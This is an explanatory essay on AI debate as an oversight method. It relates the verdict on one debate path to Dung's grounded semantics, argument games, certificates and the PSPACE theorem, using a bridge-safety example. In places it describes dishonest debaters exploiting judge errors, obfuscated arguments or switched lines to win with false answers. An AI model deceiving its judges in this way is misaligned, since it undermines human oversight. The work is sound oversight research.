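# When a verdict on one path of an AI debate matches the verdict on the whole argument graph

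## AI debate, argument graphs and the two verdicts compared

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI models argue over the answer, each looking for mistakes in what the other has said, and a judge, normally a person, decides which has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started from the fact that people can train a model by approving or disapproving of its work only where they can tell good work from bad. When a flaw is too subtle for the judge to spot, a second model can point it out, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the criticism of that criticism.

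Together, these points and replies form a structure far too large for a person to read, and a debate shows the judge one thread of it. To ask precisely when a verdict on that thread matches the verdict the whole structure would justify, we need the rules of the debate, a description of the structure, and a rule for deriving a verdict from the whole structure.

### The debate game

In the simplest version of AI debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, so each agent does best by maximising its own probability of winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues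 treat as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side believes that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. Neither side lists the beaches, the temperatures or the other possible destinations. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was then a sufficient answer to her opening proposal. A debate therefore follows a single line of argument, which is why it can be short. Irving and colleagues grant that the reason for the right answer is the entire tree of possible points and counterpoints, but they hold that one path through the tree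 is evidence about the rest if strong opponents choose it, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good.

Later versions keep this structure but change the details. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe rules they developed at OpenAI in late 2019 with human debaters. Each side supports its position with two to four short claims, then objects to the other side's claims. The other side may concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round, and later rounds repeat the process. The judge's ruling on the last round settles the entire debate. The debater instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assign each model one of two opposing statements to defend for three rounds and forbid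 it to concede. This differs from the original game, where the agents choose their own answers and neither has to lie. With assigned sides, a debater has to defend a false statement whenever either statement is false.

### Attack graphs and grounded acceptance

Computer scientists worked out how to evaluate a whole body of conflicting arguments well before anyone proposed AI debate. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced such a body to a graph in which each argument is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that the first argument attacks the second. The graph leaves out everything else, including each argument's premises, wording and persuasive force. Researchers call this graph an abstract argumentation framework; "attack graph" is a plainer name.

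A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set S *defends* an argument a if, for every argument b that attacks a, some member of S attacks b. S need not contain a. If nothing attacks a, every set defends it, including the empty set.

Dung used these to define a function F that takes a set of arguments S and returns every argument that S defends. The *grounded set* is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) states a procedure for finding it in a finite graph. The procedure starts with the empty set S₀, computes Sₖ₊₁ = F(Sₖ), and stops when a step adds nothing. It first accepts the arguments that face no attack, then the arguments that those defend, then the arguments that the enlarged set defends, and so on.

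The rule accepts an argument that belongs to the grounded set, rejects an argument that some member of the grounded set attacks, and leaves the rest undecided. Dung's example of undecided arguments is an old puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was a Republican and therefore presumably not a pacifist, but also a Quaker and therefore presumably a pacifist. The two arguments attack each other, so the iteration stops at once with the empty set, and the rule cautiously leaves both undecided.

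Other acceptance rules include the *preferred* rule, which looks for a largest conflict-free set that defends all its members, and the *stable* rule, which looks for a conflict-free set that attacks everything outside it. Below, acceptance means grounded acceptance unless another rule is named. Grounded acceptance is convenient because every graph has exactly one grounded set, whereas some graphs have no stable set (Baumann, Doutre and colleagues, 2021, *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation*).

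### A running example

Suppose two models debate whether a town can reopen a bridge. The thesis and the arguments around it are these:

- **T**: the bridge is safe to reopen.
- **A1** attacks T: an inspector found a crack in the north girder.
- **D1** attacks A1: a crew has since replaced that girder.
- **A2** attacks T: a sensor shows that the south bearing has shifted beyond its limit.
- **D2** attacks A2: the sensor was faulty, so its reading counts for nothing.
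- **E** attacks D2: a survey by hand gave the same figure as the sensor.

The whole attack graph fits on one line:

```
D1 → A1 → T ← A2 ← D2 ← E
```

The iteration takes three steps.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S₀ | empty | starting point |
| S₁ = F(S₀) | {D1, E} | nothing attacks D1 or E |
| S₂ = F(S₁) | {D1, E, A2} | the only attacker of A2 is D2, and E attacks D2 |
| S₃ = F(S₂) | {D1, E, A2} | no further argument qualifies, so the process stops |

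T is not in the grounded set. D1 defends T against A1, but only D2 could defend it against A2, and D2 is excluded because E attacks it and nothing attacks E. Since A2 is in the grounded set and attacks T, the rule rejects T, so on these arguments the bridge should stay closed.

The choice of acceptance rule makes no difference for the bridge graph, because every chain of attacks in it ends after at most three steps. Dung proved that if a graph has no endless chain of attacks (a cycle counts as endless), its grounded set is also its only preferred set and its only stable set.

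### Decomposition trees

Much of the mathematical work on AI debate uses a different structure, the *decomposition tree*, in which the arrows stand for dependence. The tree splits a claim into subclaims and splits those again until the pieces are small enough for a person to judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version. Each claim above the bottom level has q subclaims, and the tree is d levels deep. A fixed rule, the *one-step aggregator*, computes an answer to a claim from the answers to its q subclaims. The rule must be sound, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims always produce the correct answer to the claim above. Each claim at the bottom corresponds to a single question that human judgment answers yes or no.

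The rule at each node can take many forms. With AND, the claim holds only if every subclaim holds. For example, the bridge is safe if the girders are sound, the bearings are within limits and the deck is sound. With majority, the claim holds if most subclaims do. Li and colleagues give the example of a statistical assumption that one would trust if most of the correct, published papers in the field supported it, with one subclaim per paper. Checking everything means judging qᵈ bottom-level claims, where q is the number of subclaims at each node and d is the number of levels. With 99 subclaims at each node and three levels, that is 970,299 human judgments.

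A debate over such a tree also follows one path. In what *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls naive recursive debate, the first debater splits the claim and states an answer to each subclaim. The second debater picks one subclaim to dispute, the first debater splits that one, and they continue downward until the judge can settle a single small question. (The second debater may have no feasible way of telling which subclaim is the false one, and this is the source of the obfuscated arguments problem.)

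The two structures are easy to confuse because both look like trees in simple cases and both can produce a debate that follows one branch. They are also closely related mathematically. In an attack graph without cycles, an argument stands exactly when none of its attackers stands, so one can start from the arguments with no attackers and work inward, just as one computes answers up a decomposition tree. In the bridge example, D1 and E stand, so A1 and D2 fall. Because D2 falls, A2 stands, and so T falls. In effect, every node in the attack graph has the same rule, "yes if all the attackers get a no".

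The important difference is that a decomposition tree ends in questions that somebody answers, while an attack graph ends in arguments that stand by default because nothing attacks them. A judge can check whether the claim "the deck is sound" is true, but cannot tell from D1 that nobody has an objection to it, or from T and A1 that A2 also exists.

Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* assumes that every bad proposal has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has a defeater in turn. This amounts to an attack graph. In a reply, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah showed how to recast it as a tree of subquestions by including questions of the form "what is the best defeater of this answer?" The translation works only if the judge takes the answers to those questions on faith. Converting an attack graph into a decomposition tree therefore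 adds the assumption that the debaters have searched the counterarguments and put forward the best one.

Attack graphs handle cumulative evidence poorly. Under Dung's definitions, a single undefeated attacker defeats an argument. The debate game is similar, since Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made several. They concede that this rule fits badly with a case that combines many weak pieces of evidence into a strong one. They suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated. A majority rule in a decomposition tree handles such cases more naturally, because the claim can still hold if one paper is rejected.

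Real arguments mix the two relations. For example, the case for closing the bridge contains a step about the sensor, and an attack on that step damages the whole case. *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) therefore adds to Dung's graph an explicit relation between an argument and its parts, separate from direct attack. The two pure structures are enough for comparing the verdict on a path with the verdict on the whole graph, as long as it is clear which structure each theorem is about.

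### The path verdict and the full-graph verdict

The *full-graph verdict* is the status of the thesis given all relevant arguments and the attacks among them. An argument is relevant if a chain of attacks leads from it to the thesis; other arguments cannot affect the thesis under the grounded rule. For the bridge, the full-graph verdict is rejection. In a decomposition tree, the corresponding verdict is the answer at the top when every answer at the bottom is correct.

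The *path verdict* is the judge's ruling on the thesis after seeing one line of argument. Human judges are unpredictable, so we start with an ideal judge who considers only the stated arguments, treats each as an attack on the one before it, and applies the grounded rule to the resulting chain. The last argument stands because no stated argument attacks it. The one before it falls, the one before that stands, and so on back to the thesis. The thesis survives if an even number of replies follow it and fails if the number is odd, so the debater who spoke last wins.

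Dung had the same idea. He opens his paper with the proverb that the person with the last word laughs best, and later describes an exchange in which one speaker offers A0, the other attacks it with A1, the first defends with A2 and the second attacks that with A3. A0 is then defeated, even though A3 doesn't attack it directly, but this conclusion depends on the exchange ending there.

The bridge debate can stop in several places:

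| What the judge sees | Path verdict on T | Same as the full graph? |
|---|---|---|
| T, A1 | reject | yes, though A1 itself fails |
| T, A1, D1 | accept | no |
| T, A2 | reject | yes |
| T, A2, D2 | accept | no |
| T, A2, D2, E | reject | yes |

The debate can go wrong here in two ways. The line T, A2, D2 follows the right branch but ends one move too early, perhaps because the statement limit ran out. A longer debate would have fixed this. The line T, A1, D1 is worse because nobody has a reply to D1, so extra rounds on that branch would not help. The debater arguing against T attacked the girder when it should have attacked the bearing. Every attack the judge saw was good, D1 does defeat A1, and the judge applied the rule correctly. The mistake was the choice of A1 over A2, which the judge had no means of assessing. Irving and colleagues rely on strong play to exclude this case.

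The first row is suspect for the opposite reason. The judge reaches the right verdict using an argument that fails in the full graph, and one more move would have reversed the ruling. So a match between the two verdicts in a particular debate is weak evidence that the path represented the graph. A reason why the verdicts had to match would be better evidence.

The two verdicts also differ when a thesis is undecided. On a chain, the ideal judge always accepts or rejects the thesis, because the last argument goes unanswered. In the Nixon case, suppose one debater argues that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other replies that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. The judge then rejects the first claim, and if the order is swapped, the judge rejects the second. On the full graph both claims are undecided, a verdict that no such chain can produce. Irving and colleagues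 want judges to reward an agent who argues successfully that the question cannot be settled, but that requires a judge who can do more than accept or reject.

The full graph is an idealisation. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) points out that abstract argumentation assumes fixed arguments with fixed relations between them, whereas debaters construct their arguments as they go. No one has a list of every relevant argument about a bridge, let alone about a research paper or a piece of software. The full-graph verdict is a standard of comparison that people can seldom compute outside small examples.

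### Agreement with the graph and truth about the world

A path verdict that matches the full-graph verdict may still be false, because Dung's definitions don't refer to whether premises are true. Suppose the surveyor in the bridge example measured the wrong bearing and left no trace of the mistake. No one has an argument against E, so E stands and the full-graph verdict rejects T, even though the bridge is safe. *On the acceptability of arguments … 25 years later*, a retrospective on Dung's theory, similarly separates accepting from believing. A person may, for example, accept a supreme court's decision without believing it.

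In this version of the story, the misleading path T, A1, D1 gives the right verdict about the bridge. Its verdict differs from the full graph's, but the full graph's verdict is wrong, so the two errors cancel. An experimenter who compared the debate's outcome with the facts would record a success.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) present a formal model in which the *debate error* is the gap between the winning answer and the true answer in a given state of the world. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always brings this error to zero. The debate error is what matters to someone deciding whether to use debate, but it does not distinguish a bad choice of path from a false premise. Better play or more paths can help with a bad choice of path, while a false premise calls for better evidence.

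Where the material is too large for the judge, Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of it, such as a passage from a document or a region of an image. They warn that debate works only if what the debaters reveal cannot be a lie. For example, two agents cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. When OpenAI announced *AI safety via debate* (2018), it also said there was no guarantee that the agents would reach optimal play or that their statements would be correct.

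A recent system shows how a false premise can pass through a correctly evaluated graph. Han and colleagues use attack graphs to check factual claims against retrieved documents. Each piece of evidence becomes an argument, and a model scores its credibility. When two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. The program then computes the grounded set exactly and passes it to a language model for the final answer. If a false document scores higher than every document that contradicts it, nothing attacks it, so it enters the grounded set and excludes the true documents among them. With this filtering, accuracy reached 80.5% on one fact-checking benchmark and 87.5% on another. The remaining errors can come from the documents, the scores or the final model, but not from failing to evaluate part of the graph.

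## How much of a graph proves that an argument is accepted

A judge who read the whole attack graph would not be misled by the path T, A1, D1 in the bridge example, but a judge needs much less than the whole graph. Researchers in formal argumentation have measured how much less by studying *argument games*, in which a proponent defends an argument, an opponent attacks it, and the rules link the result to grounded acceptance.

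### Winning an exchange and having a winning strategy

One of the earliest games is the Standard Grounded Game. The proponent states the thesis, then the opponent and proponent take turns stating an argument that attacks the previous one. The proponent may not repeat an argument, which stops the game from running forever when arguments attack each other in a circle. A player with no legal move loses.

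On the bridge graph, the proponent wins the path T, A1, D1, although the grounded rule rejects T. A proponent may therefore win a single exchange only because the opponent chose the wrong attack.

A *winning strategy* proves that an argument is accepted. It is a plan that gives the proponent a reply to everything the opponent might do. Caminada and Dunne (2019), in *Strong admissibility revisited*, define it as a tree with the thesis at the root. Each of the proponent's arguments is followed by all the arguments that attack it, and each of the opponent's arguments is followed by exactly one reply. Every branch has to end in a win for the proponent. An argument belongs to the grounded set exactly when such a tree exists for it. T has no such tree, because the tree would have to contain A2, the only reply to A2 is D2, and the opponent then wins the branch with E. If we delete E from the graph,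 the branches (T, A1, D1) and (T, A2, D2) together form a winning strategy, so T is accepted.

The lack of a winning strategy shows only that the grounded rule does not accept the thesis. In the Nixon case, the proponent loses because the only reply to the opponent would repeat the opening argument, yet the claim is undecided rather than rejected. Proving that a thesis is rejected requires proving that one of its attackers is accepted. In the bridge example, that attacker is A2, and its winning strategy is the single branch A2, D2, E. That branch proves the full-graph verdict only to a judge who knows that D2 is the only attack on A2 and that nothing attacks E.

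### Counting the branches

Suppose each turn allows b possible replies, the players take 2m turns after the thesis with the opponent going first, and the judge can tell who has won at the end of each path. The tree then has b²ᵐ ends, and a single path reaches one of them. A proof that the thesis stands must include all b replies at each of the opponent's m turns but only one at each of the proponent's, so it has bᵐ ends. A proof that the thesis falls is the same size, with the roles swapped.

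With three replies at each turn, the numbers are:

| | Ends, four turns | Arguments, four turns | Ends, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tree | 81 | 121 | 59,049 |
| Proof | 9 | 25 | 243 |
| One path | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The number of ends in a proof is only the square root of the number in the tree, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the debate. The proof for a twenty-turn debate has 59,049 ends.

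The count assumes that no argument appears in two places. In real disputes the same argument often answers several objections, and a tree then repeats it in each branch where it is used. Caminada and Dunne describe a family of graphs in which this copying can make the tree far larger than the graph. The thesis has two attackers, each with a single reply. Both replies face the same two further attackers, each of which again has a single reply. This pattern repeats until one unattacked argument answers the last pair of attackers. The smallest version they draw has 8 arguments and a winning strategy with 4 branches. By their formula, a version with 40 arguments has a winning strategy with 1,024 branches and 4,093 nodes, nearly all of them repeats.

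### Covering several branches in one discussion

Players can avoid the repeats by keeping a record of what they have already settled. In *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* (2012), Caminada and Podlaszewski built the Grounded Persuasion Game on this idea. They objected that an exchange in the Standard Grounded Game deals with only one attacker of the thesis, which gives a sceptic no reason to accept the thesis while other attackers remain.

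In their game, the proponent *claims* that the thesis stands and the opponent asks *why*. The proponent answers *because* all the thesis's attackers fall, and names them. The opponent then picks one and asks why it falls, and the proponent names an argument that defeats it. The opponent *concedes* a point only when its earlier concessions force it to. A point that the proponent has asserted and the opponent has not yet conceded is an *open issue*. The proponent may not use an open issue as a reason, which prevents circular arguments.

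One of Caminada and Podlaszewski's examples has a thesis with three attackers, all defeated by the same argument. Once the opponent concedes that argument in one branch, the other two branches close without further discussion, and the whole exchange takes sixteen moves. They prove that the grounded rule accepts an argument exactly when the proponent can win at least one discussion about it, and that the length of a discussion grows only linearly with the number of arguments in the graph.

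The words "at least one" hide a problem, which Caminada, in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, pointed out in 2015. With relabelled arguments, his example is this graph, where the thesis is Z:

```
V → W → X → Y → Z
    W → Z
```

Nothing attacks V, so W falls, X stands, Y falls and Z stands. The proponent claims Z and says that its attackers W and Y both fall. If the opponent asks about W first, the proponent cites V and the opponent concedes that W falls. The opponent then asks about Y, the proponent cites X, and the opponent has to concede X because its only attacker, W, has fallen. But if the opponent asks about Y first, the proponent cites X and the opponent asks why X stands. The only possible answer is that W falls, which the rules forbid because W is still an open issue. The proponent loses and could not have avoided it by choosing differently, even though Z is in the grounded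 set. The proponent therefore wins only if the opponent asks about W first. In AI debate, where training rewards each side for winning, the opponent would learn to ask about Y first.

Caminada also finds it unnatural that the proponent has to list the arguments against its own position, something people rarely do except by mistake.

### The grounded discussion game

Caminada's replacement, the Grounded Discussion Game, has four moves. The proponent can only claim that an argument *has to be* the case, meaning that the grounded rule accepts it. The opponent can claim that an attacker *can be* the case, meaning that nobody has yet ruled it out. The opponent can also *concede* one of the proponent's arguments or *retract* one of its own. It must concede an argument once it has retracted all of that argument's attackers, and it must retract an argument once it has conceded one of that argument's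 attackers. These forced moves come before any new argument.

With E deleted from the bridge graph, a discussion of T runs as follows:

| Step | Move | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proponent: T has to be the case | opening claim |
| 2 | Opponent: A1 can be the case | A1 attacks T |
| 3 | Proponent: D1 has to be the case | D1 attacks A1 |
| 4 | Opponent concedes D1 | nothing attacks D1 |
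| 5 | Opponent retracts A1 | the opponent has conceded D1, which attacks A1 |
| 6 | Opponent: A2 can be the case | A2 attacks T, the latest claim still open |
| 7 | Proponent: D2 has to be the case | D2 attacks A2 |
| 8 | Opponent concedes D2 | with E gone, nothing attacks D2 |
| 9 | Opponent retracts A2 | the opponent has conceded D2, which attacks A2 |
| 10 | Opponent concedes T | the opponent has retracted both attackers of T |

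The discussion covers both branches, and the proponent wins because the opponent has conceded the thesis. If we put E back, the opponent answers step 7 with E, the proponent has no reply, and the discussion ends without a concession.

The proponent carries the burden of proof. If the same argument comes up twice, whether as a claim or as an objection, the discussion stops and the proponent loses. This prevents circular arguments, but an opponent who could jump between branches could use the rule to defeat a correct thesis. Caminada's *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)* gives an example with nine arguments, where the thesis has two attackers and one further objection threatens the replies to both. The opponent raises that objection in one branch, waits for an answer, then jumps to the other branch before the answer is settled and raises the objection again. The repetition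 ends the discussion, and the proponent loses even though the thesis is correct. The rules therefore make the opponent respond to the latest claim it has not conceded. Under that rule, the proponent wins the discussion of the nine-argument graph in eighteen moves.

Caminada proves three results about the game:

- If the proponent wins a discussion, the thesis is in the grounded set.
- If the thesis is in the grounded set, the proponent has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does.
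- With that strategy, the number of moves is exactly twice the number of arguments that come up.

The strategy relies on numbering the arguments. An unattacked argument gets 1. An accepted argument gets one more than the highest number among its attackers, and a rejected argument gets one more than the lowest number among the accepted arguments that attack it. In the bridge graph without E, D1 and D2 get 1, A1 and A2 get 2, and T gets 3. When the proponent has a choice, it plays the accepted argument with the lowest number. The numbers then keep falling until the opponent concedes or retracts something, so no argument can come up twice. In the 40-argument graph that needed a tree of 4,093 nodes, the proponent wins in 80 moves with this strategy.

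A lost discussion still doesn't prove that the thesis fails, since the proponent may have played badly. Caminada gives an example in which the proponent answers an objection with an argument that leads into a circle, although a better answer was available.

| | Standard game | Persuasion game | Discussion game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One win proves acceptance | no | yes | yes |
| A proponent with an accepted thesis can always win | yes | no | yes |
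| Moves needed for a proof | can be exponential | linear | linear |

For the short discussion, the proponent has to number the arguments, which needs a map of the relevant part of the graph. According to Caminada, playing a whole game takes on the order of n³ computation for n arguments. That is feasible for a program that has the graph as a file, but debaters arguing about a bridge or a research paper have no such file.

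The guarantee also depends on the opponent knowing every attacker, because the rule for conceding refers to all of them. If the opponent didn't know about the sensor, it would concede T right after step 5, and the discussion would look complete even though T is rejected in the full graph (with E back in it). Certificates must meet stronger conditions to remain valid when arguments may be missing.

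### Which arguments a certificate needs

Every objection or reply in these games attacks an argument already stated, so only relevant arguments, those with a chain of attacks leading to the thesis T, can come up. Leaving out the others doesn't change the verdict on T, because whether the grounded rule accepts T depends only on T's attackers, their attackers, and so on. Arguments that T attacks make no difference unless a chain of attacks leads from them back to T.

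A *certificate*, a part of the graph that is enough to prove the full-graph verdict, can be smaller still. If three separate arguments defeat the same objection, the certificate needs only one of them. *Strong admissibility*, which Baroni and Giacomin introduced and Caminada and Dunne developed, makes this idea precise. A set of arguments is strongly admissible if each member is defended by a strongly admissible subset that does not contain that member. The empty set counts as strongly admissible, so the definition builds up from arguments that need no defence.

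In the bridge graph without E, the set {D1, D2, T} is strongly admissible because D1 and D2 have no attackers and together they defend T. In the Nixon case, the Quaker argument defends itself by attacking its only attacker, but a strongly admissible set cannot rely on self-defence, so no such set contains the argument.

The grounded set is the largest strongly admissible set, so an argument is accepted if it belongs to any strongly admissible set. In the original bridge graph, {E, A2} is enough to show that A2 is accepted and T is therefore rejected, even though it leaves out the arguments about the girder and its replacement. Caminada and Dunne prove that the proponent's arguments in a winning strategy for the Standard Grounded Game form a strongly admissible set, and the arguments that the opponent has conceded at every stage of the discussion game form one too. Caminada's *Strong Admissibility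 and Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* extends the concept to infinite graphs in which each argument has finitely many attackers.

Someone who has the graph can easily check a proposed certificate by running the usual procedure for finding the grounded set, keeping only members of the certificate at each step. The certificate is valid if the procedure recovers all of it. The work grows with the square of the number of arguments.

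Finding the smallest certificate is hard because one reply may answer several objections, so the best reply to one objection depends on the choices made elsewhere. *Minimal Strong Admissibility* (Caminada and Dunne, 2020) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certificate of at most a given size exists, where size counts both the accepted arguments and the rejected ones they answer. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof translates a logical formula into a graph. Each clause of the formula becomes an objection to the thesis, the possible replies are truth values for the variables, and a small enough certificate exists only if one consistent choice of truth values answers every clause.

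In practice, near-minimal certificates seem easy to find. In *Tractable Algorithms for Strong Admissibility*, Caminada and Harikrishnan (2024) present an algorithm that builds up from the unattacked arguments until it reaches the thesis, then prunes whatever the thesis doesn't need. Of 994 graphs from competitions for argumentation software, they tested it on the 277 that had a non-empty grounded set. On average, its certificates were 25% of the size of the full grounded result (accepted and rejected arguments together) and 3% larger than the smallest possible. It found the smallest possible certificate in 91% of cases. It can miss the smallest certificate because it selects defences that end quickly. In one graph, it selects a reply with three attackers over a reply with a longer but unbranched defence, and uses nine arguments when seven would be enough.

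These results suggest that a debate judge might often need to see only a modest part of the graph. But competition graphs may be very different from graphs of the arguments about a real question, and the algorithm had the whole graph before it started pruning.

### Dialogues that build the graph as they go

The games so far reveal parts of an existing graph. But when people or AI systems argue, each brings different information, and the graph grows as they speak. Fan and Toni model such exchanges between agents in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*. They prove soundness for the grounded rule and two others, so if a claim succeeds in a dialogue under one of these rules, that rule would accept it.

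*A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds* (van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil, 2025) sets a stricter target. A claim should be winning in the graph of statements exactly when it follows, under the chosen acceptance rule, from the beliefs that the participants have stated. Unstated beliefs don't count, so if nobody in the bridge debate mentions the survey done by hand, T can win in a dialogue that meets this target.

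Reaching the target is difficult because participants have limited computing power. Standard theories assume that a reasoner can construct every argument that follows from a set of beliefs and can check that each argument's premises are consistent and that none is superfluous. Van Berkel and colleagues drop these assumptions and let a participant assume the other side's premises for the sake of argument to show that they contradict each other. The benchmark for a correct conclusion comes from logic. A reasoner keeps as many of the highest-priority beliefs as are consistent, then continues down the order of priority. There may be several ways to do this, and a cautious reasoner accepts what follows from all of them.

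Van Berkel and colleagues' central result for the grounded rule is that every conclusion it accepts is correct by this benchmark, but it can miss correct conclusions. Their counterexample, applied to the bridge, starts with an argument that the bridge cannot carry buses because the deck and the bearings are both original. Two reports with the highest priority each state that the deck and the bearings are not both original, but they disagree about the year of the last repair. Every consistent way of sorting out the beliefs keeps one of the reports, and so keeps the point on which they agree. Under the grounded rule, however, the reports defeat each other because they disagree about the year, so the rule accepts neither report nor the point they share. This leaves the objection about buses unanswered. Van Berkel and colleagues conjecture that splitting each report into separate statements would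 fix the problem.

Van Berkel and colleagues leave the dialogue itself to future work. Existing games need adapting because, in their theory, whether one argument defeats another can depend on which premises the proponent has already committed to.

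## Why optimal play would make one path enough

To prove that a thesis stands, you have to answer every attack on it, but a single path includes only one. Irving and colleagues address this by assuming that the debaters play optimally. If the opponent chose the attack most likely to succeed and it failed, the judge can infer that the other attacks would have failed too, without seeing them.

The theory needs the *honest-debater-wins assumption*, which is that the debater defending the correct answer has a winning reply to every move and can find it. This is stronger than the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Barnes and colleagues designed their tests with people around this assumption. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, the other defended a clearly worse one, and a dishonest strategy that reliably won would have counted as a negative result.

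### Backward induction

We can treat a debate about T as a game in which each position is the list of statements so far. At an end position, let the value be 1 if the judge accepts T and 0 if the judge rejects it. Earlier positions get their values by working backwards:

- Where the proponent moves, the value is the highest value among the next positions.
- Where the opponent moves, the value is the lowest value among the next positions.

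An optimal player always moves to a position with the same value as the current one, because a position's value is the value of the best position the player can move to. The value therefore stays constant along an optimally played path, so the judge's ruling at the end equals the value at the start.

In the bridge graph, the opponent has no reply after T, A1, D1, so attacking with A1 leads to a value of 1. After T, A2, D2, E, the proponent has no reply, so attacking with A2 leads to 0. The opponent picks A2, so the value at the start is 0 and the judge rejects T, which matches the verdict on the full graph.

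The same thing happens in every finite attack graph without cycles, provided that the debate can run to its end. A player who has just stated an argument wins exactly when none of the possible replies wins for the other side. Likewise, an argument in the graph is accepted exactly when none of the arguments attacking it is accepted, so the verdict from the game matches the verdict on the whole graph.

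An optimal path is weaker evidence than a certificate, because anyone with the graph can check a certificate. A judge who sees only T, A2, D2, E has to trust that the proponent had no better answer to A2 than D2. Trusting this lets the judge read one path instead of a whole proof tree.

### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much a judge could gain from this trust. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

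With no debaters, H can answer only the questions that it can work out by itself. If Alice may make one statement x, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a puzzle has a solution. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins when some x makes H say yes for every y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there exists" for Alice or "for all" for Bob. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that each of these problems has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

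The proof is short because it relies mostly on a textbook result. Every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula of this alternating kind, with polynomially many turns and a polynomial-time check at the end. The judge runs the check, Alice chooses the "there exists" values, and Bob chooses the "for all" values. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, so by backward induction, she wins under optimal play exactly when it is true.

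The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that is designed for the problem and never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They take it as a sign that the judge's weakness need not limit what debate can supervise.

### Counting primes by following the lie

One example is counting the primes among all numbers of up to n bits. The judge can easily check whether any single number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers, too many to check one by one.

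Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The judge will notice if her two counts don't add up to seven, and if they do, at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half the same way, and so on.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
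|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. This took the judge four additions and one primality check. For 100-bit numbers, the debate would take 100 splits, while a direct count would cover about 10³⁰ numbers. If Alice had said six and split the range truthfully, Bob would have had no false count to attack.

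One path is enough because Alice's counts summarise the parts of the range that nobody examines, and those counts must add up to her original answer. But Bob has to know which half's count is false, and for that he needs the true counts. With unlimited computing power he can calculate them, whereas debaters with limited computation may know that a claim is false without being able to locate the error.

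The same halving works for a simulation with exponentially many steps, as long as each step is deterministic. It fails if the steps involve chance, because Alice could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible on its own while the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob would then have no particular step to dispute.

### What the argument needs

The backward-induction argument rests on four conditions:

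1. Each side finds its best reply.
2. The judge rules correctly at the end of the path.
3. A debater who switches to another line of argument loses.
4. Play stops only when no further reply would change the judge's mind.

The bridge example gives a wrong verdict if any one of them fails. In the third row, E is missing from the graph, so T should stand.

| What goes wrong | Debate | Path verdict on T | Full-graph verdict |
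|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent overlooks A2 | T, A1, D1 | accept | reject |
| The judge wrongly dismisses the hand survey | T, A2, D2, E | accept | reject |
| The opponent switches lines on the last of three replies | T, A1, D1, then A2 | reject | accept |
| The debate stops before E | T, A2, D2 | accept | reject |

A judge's mistakes do more harm when the debaters play well. Suppose E is again missing and the judge's only mistake is to disbelieve D1, the replacement of the girder. An opponent who picked an attack at random would reach that mistake half the time, but an optimal opponent always picks A1 and wins. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, or training people to judge.

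The ban on switching keeps debates short and stops a debater from dropping a beaten objection and ending on a new one that nobody has time to answer. In Irving and colleagues' image experiment, the lying player did much better when it could change its story midway. But under the ban, an opponent who opens with A1 and only then remembers the sensor loses, even though A2 is a good objection.

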